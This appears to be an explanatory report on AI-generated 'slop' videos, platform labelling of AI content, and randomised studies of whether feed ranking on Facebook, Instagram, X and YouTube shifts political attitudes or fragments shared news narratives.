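A speaker in a discussion published by Brookings (2026) described YouTube tutorials on making money from children's attention with "faceless" videos, in which the maker never appears. The advice was to use AI to mass-produce nursery rhymes and alphabet songs until one trended. If each clip independently had a 1% chance of taking off, posting 100 would raise the chance of at least one success to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

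Critics call the result AI slop, meaning cheap, mass-produced material made mainly to attract engagement. Not everyone who makes it would accept the term. NPR (2025) interviewed Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines who ran a channel of AI-generated kitten clips. He made one or two clips a day and described the work as creative and fun.

### Sora, Vibes and the ordinary feed

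In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed of only AI-generated videos. OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September, and it quickly went viral. In March 2026 the company announced it was closing the app, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it used too much computing power. Constantin (2026) gives this reason in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes the closure as part of a cull of "side projects" that needed a lot of servers. The closure is therefore weak evidence that viewers had rejected AI-made video.

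Meta's equivalent, Vibes, began inside the Meta AI app. By February 2026 Meta was testing it as a separate app, eWeek reported in *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Meta spoke of "strong early traction" but would not give user numbers, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*. Meta's help pages refer to Vibes apps and websites.

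Most people come across AI-made videos in feeds they already use. Estimates of how common these videos are vary widely because they are based on samples of different things.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* classed 294 of the first 500 videos shown to one new TikTok account as slop, a figure that has been widely repeated. According to Net Influencer, slop included low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices, as well as videos with obviously AI-generated pictures. A similar test on YouTube Shorts found 104 out of 500. One account is a very small sample, nobody outside Kapwing has confirmed the TikTok figure, and the company has an interest in the subject because it sells video-editing software.

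New York Times journalists tested what YouTube recommends to young children. They watched videos from popular channels such as CoComelon and Bluey, then scrolled through Shorts for 15 minutes at a time and checked the recommended videos by hand, reviewing more than 1,000 in all (The New York Times, *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*). In one of these sessions, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated pictures (The Star's edition of the story, *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, 2026).

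*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the research group AI Forensics, covers search results on TikTok and Instagram rather than feeds, because a feed shows more AI-made videos to people who engage with them.

| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapwing | First 500 videos on one new TikTok account | 59% slop |
| Kapwing | First 500 YouTube Shorts on one new account | 21% AI-generated |
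| The New York Times | One 15-minute Shorts session after a CoComelon video | More than 40% with AI-generated pictures |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | Top search results for common hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, June 2025 | About 25% AI-generated |

None of these figures measures the share of AI-made video in an average person's feed, but the independent counts support the broader point that someone can see a lot of it without looking for it.

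Some AI-made content also reaches very large audiences. AI Forensics identified 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing else. According to its *Agentic AI Accounts*, they published more than 43,000 posts with over 4.5 billion views, an average of roughly 105,000 per post. The material included fake medical advice and sexualised images of women with childlike features. The average is a poor guide to how many views a typical AI-made post gets, since researchers are more likely to notice successful accounts.

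Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) estimates that AI generated 24% of the misinformation it identified on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, so most of the misinformation on both platforms was not AI-generated.

### Labels

TikTok and YouTube require creators to label realistic AI-generated content. Instagram requires labels for realistic video and audio but not for images. X offers a label but doesn't require creators to use it. All four platforms also add labels automatically, mostly by looking for hidden marks that AI tools leave in a file.

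Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to include such marks. Those who use it to make deepfakes, which in EU law are fakes that could pass for genuine, must also visibly label them as AI-made. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, and they may make up a large share of those who post AI-made videos.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how well platforms label AI-generated content. In September 2026 they generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them from empty accounts. Fifteen of the files carried detectable marks. After 24 hours, Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of the 8 videos it received. In total, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

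This was an improvement on a year earlier, when Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. But progress has been uneven. When Indicator repeated its test in March 2026, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. In September, YouTube missed the OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

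Uploads from empty accounts are an easy test, because nobody has tried to hide where the files came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected posts the four platforms were already recommending, by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They examined 400 of these by hand and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried a platform label. They found more deepfakes by searching for AI-related keywords. Across both sets, the deepfakes with a view count had a median of 160,000 views.

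The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they could see clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to have an AI label. The sample is also too small to compare platforms reliably.

Even a correct label can be easy to miss. Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, which viewers have to tap to see. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks. Someone who saves a clip from one app and posts it on another may therefore bypass the automatic check without meaning to.

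### Payment and viewers' responses

Platforms have a conflict of interest over AI-made videos. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), the largest platforms pay successful creators, including those who post slop, and are developing their own AI video tools. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has called managing slop a priority for 2026. Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, said Facebook treats slop the same as content made by people and that users' responses determine how much of it they see.

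Search Engine Journal cites a Guardian analysis in which nearly 10% of YouTube's 100 fastest-growing channels posted only AI-generated videos. It also cites Kapwing's estimate that one Indian channel, which shows a realistic monkey in dramatic human situations, earns $4.25 million a year. Kapwing based this estimate on view counts, so the channel's actual income may be quite different.

YouTube's rules exclude mass-produced and repetitive videos from payment, whether or not AI made them. After the New York Times article, the company removed some videos and suspended five channels from its payment programme, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Penalizes Channels After NYT Finds Algorithm Flooding Kids’ Feeds*. Two hundred organisations wrote to YouTube and its owner, Google, about the problem in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Suspending channels after journalists find them does little to deter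 someone who can start another the same day.

Facebook's approach depends on engagement being a fair measure of what people want. AI-made videos give a particular reason to doubt this, because someone may watch a strange clip twice only to work out whether it is real. Bots can also inflate likes, and a toddler who stares at an animated alphabet is not really choosing to watch it.

When viewers know that AI made a post, they tend to respond less warmly. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise recent studies in which people said they wanted all AI-generated content on social media labelled, and others in which labelled posts attracted less engagement. In some studies, labels also made people doubt true claims that came with AI-generated pictures, or trust misleading AI-made posts that had no label. Some deepfake videos still influenced viewers who had read a warning that the videos were fake.

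Creators who disclose their use of AI may get fewer likes and less reach than those who don't, which gives them a reason not to label their own videos. Even so, creators themselves added about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok.

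## Does feed ranking change political opinions?

Ranking affects what people see, how long they stay and what they post. It could do this without changing their political opinions, because people also learn about politics from friends, television and news sites, and many made up their minds long ago.

Randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no measurable change in political attitudes. A randomised experiment on X in 2023 found that opinions on current issues moved to the right, but only among people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one. The surveys in these experiments cover several political attitudes, which can change independently. For example, people might come to care more about crime or inflation without changing party or feeling colder towards the other side.

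### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics work with its own researchers on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block the results. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives the sizes of the first two samples below.

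| Change to the feed | Sample | Effect on what people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users | On Facebook, 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 Facebook users | Less than half as much political news, and 31% less content from untrustworthy sources |
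| Fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups | 23,377 Facebook users | Like-minded share of the feed down from 54% to 36% |

None of the three changes had a measurable effect on affective polarization or the other main political attitudes.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with chronological feeds. The researchers had expected these feeds to reduce polarization, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Participants with Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth. The content of the feed changed less on Instagram than on Facebook. On Instagram, material from untrustworthy sources rose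 by 22% and uncivil posts did not become less common.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that participants knew less about the news after reshares were removed from their feeds. Reshared posts include some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, so participants lost more reliable information than misinformation.

The third experiment tested the common worry that hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts by like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. The average participant then saw 92 such posts a day instead of 143. Posts from the other side replaced some of them, rising from 21% of the feed to 28%, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced the rest. Participants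 were more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they still saw.

The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a small sample does not explain why the researchers found no effect.

The change in political content was smaller than the overall figures suggest. Politics made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, or about 36 of 267 posts a day. If the new ranking affected political posts in the same proportion as others, it removed about seven like-minded political posts a day. Participants could also still hear the same views elsewhere.

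Nyhan and colleagues also point out that they only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it would have raised ethical problems. Seeing more of it might polarize people even if seeing less does not make them less polarized. Three months may also have been too short to undo the effects of years on Facebook. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends who used the ranked one, so the ranking could have affected them indirectly.

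### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking while the researchers were studying it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point to 63 temporary "break-glass" measures that Meta introduced around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. The measures altered Facebook's ordinary ranked feed, which served as the comparison in the experiment.

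Bagchi and colleagues estimated from a separate set of Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that readers of the original study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

Untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6% of the ranked Facebook feed, according to the published averages. Their share of the chronological feed was 69% higher, or about 4.4%. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, that share would have been roughly 3.4% without them, and the chronological feed's share would have been roughly 28% higher instead of 69%.

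This calculation assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed and that they lasted for the whole experiment. But the drop began only on 3 November, almost six weeks in. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

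The objection therefore weakens the finding about untrustworthy content without reversing it. It matters less directly for the finding about attitudes, because participants' opinions were similar even though the two feeds still differed a lot. But it means the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Facebook's normal ranking might have had political effects that this comparison missed.

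The original researchers replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published their study. They had already acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Accounts differ on how much Meta told them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

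In Stars and Stripes (2023), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents in 2021, criticised the timing of the experiment. She argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed. If so, the experiment changed the order of posts too late, after people had chosen their sources on a platform that ranked and recommended content.

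### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Facebook and Instagram users already had ranked feeds when the 2020 experiments began, so those experiments could only test what happens when people stop using one. X lets its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Of the 4,965 people in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

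This produced two experiments in one. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who stayed put. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
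| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching on was statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarization. None of the effects of switching off was.

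Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched said the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41% compared with 33%).

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each of X's two feeds, chronological and algorithmic. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% versus 42%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%), while the share of liberal posts was almost the same (33% versus 32%). Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds, as might be expected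 in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinion, although the conservative share of political posts rose less for them (from 52.4% to 54.2%) than for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

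The shift to the right does not prove that anyone at X intended it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever content attracts engagement, and that this content happened to be more conservative in this setting. The same kind of ranking might favour the left in a country where left-wing posts attract more responses. The tilt also seems to predate Elon Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues note that Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's earlier ranking favoured right-wing content.

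The experiment tested the ranking X used, so its result for affective polarization may not hold for other rankings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), for example, reports that moving hostile political posts up or down in the feed changed affective polarization.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, none of them political. The algorithmic feed shows them a post by a conservative activist, and they follow the activist. If they later switch to the chronological feed, they still see the activist's posts, because that feed draws on the accounts they follow, including those they found through the algorithm.

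The data fit this account. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. Had they returned to the chronological feed after the seven weeks, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Those who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

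If the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram, it could reconcile the results. By 2020, participants had spent years choosing friends, pages and groups on platforms that ranked their feeds. A chronological feed would still have been full of posts from those sources, much as Haugen argued. The Meta experiments would then show that removing the ranking for three months changes little, but not how much the ranking had already influenced people.

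Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect evidence that followed accounts affect political opinions, because leaving cuts people off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. Iyer describes another, with 19,857 participants from Facebook and 15,585 from Instagram, in which a randomly chosen group stayed off the platform for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. Deactivating Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave a platform also lose contact with friends and news, so these experiments cannot show that followed accounts were responsible.

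The explanation has weaknesses on X as well. The researchers could see which accounts were followed by 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. About 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed. With roughly 280 people in each group, that is a difference of about ten people. The estimated gain in conservative content in their chronological feeds, 9 percentage points, is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5.

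No one assigned people to follow particular accounts, so the new follows may have changed people's opinions, or people whose opinions were already changing may have chosen to follow conservative activists. The explanation also seems to have come after the result, since the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says the asymmetry was "very surprising at first". The explanation could still be right, but it needs its own experiment.

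The Meta and X studies also measured different outcomes. Nyhan and colleagues focused on polarization and on whether people's views became more consistent with their own side's. If everyone had moved to the right, average consistency could have stayed the same, because conservatives would have become more consistent and liberals less so. The researchers checked for differences between liberals and conservatives and found none, but they did not ask the questions about current events that showed a change on X.

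### How strong is the evidence from X?

The result for switching the algorithmic feed on comes from 1,206 people, 24% of the sample, who had chosen the chronological feed over X's algorithmic default. On average, they were slightly older and better educated than the other participants, and they used X more for serious news. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for such differences. They could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both which feed people chose and how they responded to a new one.

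Many people on the chronological feed had probably used the default algorithmic feed at some point, so the experiment may not have been their first exposure to it. This is another problem for the idea that first exposure matters most, because if the algorithm's effects last, some of these people would already have been affected. X's ranking may have changed since they last used that feed, or they may have used it too briefly to be affected, but the experiment cannot show whether either explanation is right.

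The small size of this group cannot explain the asymmetry by itself. The test of switching off had three times as many participants, so its estimates were more precise. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the attitude index should have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. Instead it rose by 0.02, and the margin of error excluded a fall that large.

Several individual results are less secure. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feed had no effect. The p-values for X use, Republican policy priorities and views on the Trump investigations were 0.024, 0.023 and 0.022. Researchers usually accept results with p-values below 0.05, but if they test 20 outcomes that the feed does not affect, they should expect about one to pass by chance.

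To deal with this, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. The effect on this index had a p-value of 0.004, which is much stronger evidence. The 95% confidence interval still runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the headline figure to nearly twice that figure.

Imperfect compliance is a smaller concern. Among participants who installed the browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed, and 85% of participants reported keeping to theirs. Those who didn't comply are more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one. Participants assigned to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7% compared with 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the result.

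Participants knew which feed they were using, and the researchers paid them to use it. Participants did not know the hypotheses, though, and a desire to please the researchers would not easily explain why they became more critical of Zelensky after switching on the algorithm but not less critical after switching it off.

The experiment did not measure how long the change lasted, because the final survey came at the end of the seven weeks. People kept following the accounts they had found, but they may not have kept the opinions. X's ranking has also changed a great deal since 2023, and its newer model might favour conservative posts more, less or not at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but it provides little evidence of what X's feed does today.

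An experiment on individuals can also miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how a chronological feed would affect a debate as a whole, and finds that the debate would consistently become less segregated. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding of no change in individuals' affective polarization, since people in opposing camps might come across each other more often without liking each other any better.

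### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

A short experiment can test one part of the process more directly, because researchers can control every recommendation. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real videos and recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

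In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their views and returned a week later to watch up to five videos. The site started them on one video and then offered four more to choose from. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and one took the other side. In the balanced version, two took each side. Afterward, participants answered questions about the issue, the other party and the news media.

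The fourth experiment tested the idea of a rabbit hole. Some participants watched a series of videos that became steadily more extreme, while others watched a series that stayed just as extreme from one video to the next.

The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had little effect on their political attitudes. The first video did affect the views of moderates, so the experiments could detect persuasion. This suggests that a video can change someone's views a little, but that slanted recommendations don't add much to the effect, at least in one sitting.

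Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes in that sitting, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, whereas the participants on X used their assigned feed for seven weeks. They also could not build up a list of followed accounts on the site over time, which is the process that Gauthier and colleagues consider important. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people, but their results count against the stronger claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of ordinary viewers.

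### Instagram and TikTok

The best evidence for Instagram is still the 2020 experiment with about 21,000 users, but its result may no longer hold. So much of the feed now comes from accounts users don't follow that switching to a chronological feed of followed accounts would change what they see far more than it did in 2020.

Newer experiments on short-video apps have studied creators and their videos. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months around the 2024 election. Some participants were assigned creators who posted mostly about politics, and others were assigned creators who posted mostly about other things. Some were also paid to follow them. Because the creators were assigned at random, this design can separate the effect of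 following a creator from people's reasons for wanting to follow one, which the experiment on X could not do.

*Foreign influencer operations* (2026) uses a copy of TikTok to test whether influencers' pro-China videos change Americans' attitudes to China. After watching, participants rate China, its economy and its political system. The researchers also ask them to sign a petition that commemorates the Tiananmen protests and condemns the Chinese government, because a signature may reveal more than a survey answer.

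Neither experiment varies the ranking. They can show whether a creator or video persuades the people who see it, but a feed's political effect also depends on how many people it shows that content to and what it would have shown them instead.

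## Do personalised feeds break up shared narratives?

A shared narrative is an account of events that many people know, and know that others know too. When much of a country watched the same evening news, a viewer could mention the lead story at work and assume colleagues had heard it. Feed users have less reason to assume this, because they cannot see what appeared on anyone else's phone.

Recommender systems could split audiences by personalising which posts each person sees. They could also concentrate audiences, because posts that many people have already watched or liked tend to attract more viewers. The evidence suggests that major events still reach almost everyone, but people often see different explanations of them.

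### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the American activist and writer Eli Pariser made the best-known case that personalisation divides people. He argued that software that predicts what each person will like surrounds them with information selected for them alone. A golf channel is narrow too, but its viewers all see the same programmes. Someone who turns on a partisan news channel has chosen it and probably knows which way it leans. According to Pariser, people do not choose to enter a filter bubble and cannot see what the software has left out.

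An echo chamber differs from a filter bubble because people create it themselves by choosing like-minded company. Someone who follows only accounts that share their politics would be in an echo chamber even with a chronological feed. They would instead be in a filter bubble if they followed accounts from both sides but the ranking showed them only one. A platform could fix this by changing the ranking, but that would do little for a person who had chosen to hear one side.

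In practice, the effects of ranking are hard to separate from those of people's own choices. The ranking algorithm learns from what people choose, and people choose whom to follow partly from what it shows them, as happened when some participants in the experiment on X began to follow conservative activists.

### Political news on Facebook

In 2015, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to separate the effects of people's choices from those of the feed's ranking. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* used six months of data on 10.1 million users to measure how much political news from the other side was lost because of whom people had as friends, how Facebook ranked the posts and what people clicked on. Friendships and clicks removed more of it than the ranking did.

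*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2020 US election using combined data for 208 million American users. It compared all the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with the news they saw after ranking and the news they engaged with. Ideological segregation, meaning how far conservatives and liberals get their news from different sources, was high to begin with and rose at each step.

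In an invented example, a conservative user's friends, pages and groups post 100 political stories in a week, of which 60 lean conservative. She sees 40 of the stories, of which 28 lean conservative, and clicks on five, of which four do. The conservative share rises from 60% of the stories posted to 70% of those she sees and 80% of those she clicks on.

González-Bailón and colleagues found that only conservatives consumed a substantial part of the news on Facebook, with no liberal equivalent of the same size. Most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated false were in the conservative part.

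Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the 2020 data do not show a meaningful filter bubble. He cites a result in the supplement to the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues, where Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

Both results can be true because the studies used different baselines. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the ranked feed with everything available to a user, most of which nobody has time to read. Guess and colleagues compared it with a chronological feed. If the accounts that post most often are also the most partisan, a chronological feed will be more one-sided than the full set of available posts, and a ranked feed could fall between the two. The 2020 data show that liberals and conservatives saw different news,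 but are therefore weak evidence that the ranking was the main cause.

Messing also criticises studies that classify whole websites instead of individual articles. If 100 liberals read a newspaper's article on gun deaths and 100 conservatives read its article on border crossings, the newspaper appears to have a perfectly mixed audience, even though neither group read the other's article. Older studies that counted visits to websites therefore tended to make audiences look less divided than they were.

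### What two feeds have in common

The same problem arises with video feeds, where two people may see hardly any of the same videos and still hear about the same events. Suppose two users each see 200 videos, and ten of the videos appear in both feeds. Together the users have seen 390 different videos:

item overlap = videos in both feeds ÷ different videos in either feed = 10 ÷ (200 + 200 − 10) = 2.6%

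Yet 30% of each feed, or 60 videos, concerns the same event, such as an earthquake. Topic overlap compares the share of each feed that goes to each subject:

topic overlap = sum over all subjects of the smaller of the two users' shares

If the earthquake is the only subject the users have in common, their topic overlap is 30%.

Item overlap measures the share of videos that two people have both seen and could discuss. Topic overlap better indicates whether they have heard of the same events, although it depends on how broadly researchers define a topic. For example, two feeds may both be 30% "politics" without covering any of the same events.

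The two users may have heard different accounts even if their topic overlap is high. Even if all ten shared videos are about the earthquake, each user has seen 50 videos about it that the other has not. One user's videos may praise the rescuers, while the other's blame the government for letting builders ignore safety rules.

An item overlap of 2.6% would be large for a platform with a lot of videos. Two users who each see 200 videos have that overlap if they share ten (10 ÷ 390 distinct videos). If each user's 200 videos were picked at random from a million, they would share only 0.04 on average (200 × 200 ÷ 1,000,000). Ten is 250 times as many, so something must be leading both users to the same videos. They may have similar interests, or the videos may be popular with almost everyone.

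### How closed is a TikTok feed?

Personalisation makes TikTok feeds diverge. In the audit by Mosnar and colleagues, the similarity between videos changed steadily for accounts that personalised their feeds and stayed stable for accounts that did not.

Real users' feeds seem more open than this might suggest. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) compares the content of videos that TikTok users liked or shared with the videos recommended just before and after. The videos that followed a like were no closer in content to the liked video than those that preceded it, although many users believe that a like immediately brings more of the same. TikTok also recommended several kinds of content to users each day. A feed can adapt to someone's interests over days or weeks and still include a big news story.

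Personalised feeds sometimes show people stories they don't want. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) examines what people wrote about their feeds on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing photos and videos. Several users said that personalisation kept different social circles apart, so a growing audience on the app did not disturb them. Others complained that the football World Cup kept appearing in their feeds however often they chose "not interested". One person with no interest in football eventually began blocking the accounts that posted about it.

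These comments cannot show how common the problem was or what caused it. The system may have given extra weight to popular posts, or so many accounts may have posted about the World Cup that the filters missed some. Either way, the complaints don't fit well with the idea that personalised feeds keep people from seeing whatever interests everyone else.

### How popularity concentrates an audience

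In the classic experiment on popularity, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called MusicLab, where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs, while the others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each one.

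The researchers divided the people who saw download counts into eight "worlds". Each world had the same 48 songs, with all counts starting at zero, and people saw only the downloads from their own world. The researchers could therefore compare how popular the same songs became in each world. In one version of the experiment the songs appeared in a grid, and in another in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity more noticeable.

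Displaying each song's popularity made success more unequal, with the leading songs taking a larger share of the downloads. It also made success less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when popularity was displayed more prominently. Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the songs in between depended a lot on luck.

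In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. Among the 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

Recommendations can have a similar effect without showing any counts. In a 2009 paper on online shops, Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to show that a recommender can make each person's choices more varied but also more like other people's. For example, two people might each listen only to a different local band. If the system recommends the same hit band to both and they start listening to it, each listens to two bands instead of one, but they now have one of three bands in common instead of none.

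MusicLab suggests that feeds can produce shared narratives, and that which narrative spreads may be partly down to chance. If several explanations of an event are about equally appealing, an early lead could decide which one most people hear. This may apply less to news than to songs, because a person can enjoy a song because others like it, but may be less willing to accept a claim about a crime for that reason.

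The eight worlds also show how popularity and personalisation can work together. Everyone in a world saw the same counts, so their downloads converged on a few songs, but those songs could differ between worlds. A personalised feed that learns mainly from similar users could likewise lead each group to converge on its own few news stories. This happened on the artificial news site built by D'Ignazi and colleagues when it counted popularity separately for each political group.

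### Who gets news from video platforms?

How much this matters depends on how many people get their news from feeds and on what else they read or watch. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes. Its survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026 also asked where people regularly get news:

| Share who regularly get news there | All adults, 2020 | All adults, 2025 | All adults, 2026 | Ages 18–29, 2026 | Ages 65 and over, 2026 |
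|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 36% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| YouTube | 23% | 35% | 34% | 39% | 26% |
| Instagram | 11% | 20% | 23% | 43% | 8% |
| TikTok | 3% | 20% | 20% | 39% | 4% |
| X | 15% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 4% |

No single platform dominates as a news source among young adults. TikTok was slightly ahead in 2025, at 43%, according to *TikTok Just Beat YouTube and Instagram as the Top News Source* (Small, 2025). A year later Instagram was slightly ahead. The differences between age groups are much larger. Young adults are about ten times as likely as people over 65 to get news regularly from TikTok, so a student and a grandparent may hear different accounts of an event because they use different platforms, regardless of how those platforms rank posts.

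Individual commentators also compete with news organisations. Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* reports that 21% of American adults regularly got news from influencers on social media in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Across the 48 countries and territories surveyed for Oxford University's annual Digital News Report, 27% of people get news from such creators each week, according to the 2026 edition's chapter *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world*, from the Reuters Institute.

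In the United States, 15% of people say that creators meet all or most of their need for news, and only 3% use no other source. That 3% are more likely than other Americans to identify as very left-wing or very right-wing, but the survey cannot show whether creators led them to these views or whether people with such views had already given up on other news. Most people use creators alongside other sources, for explanation and commentary.

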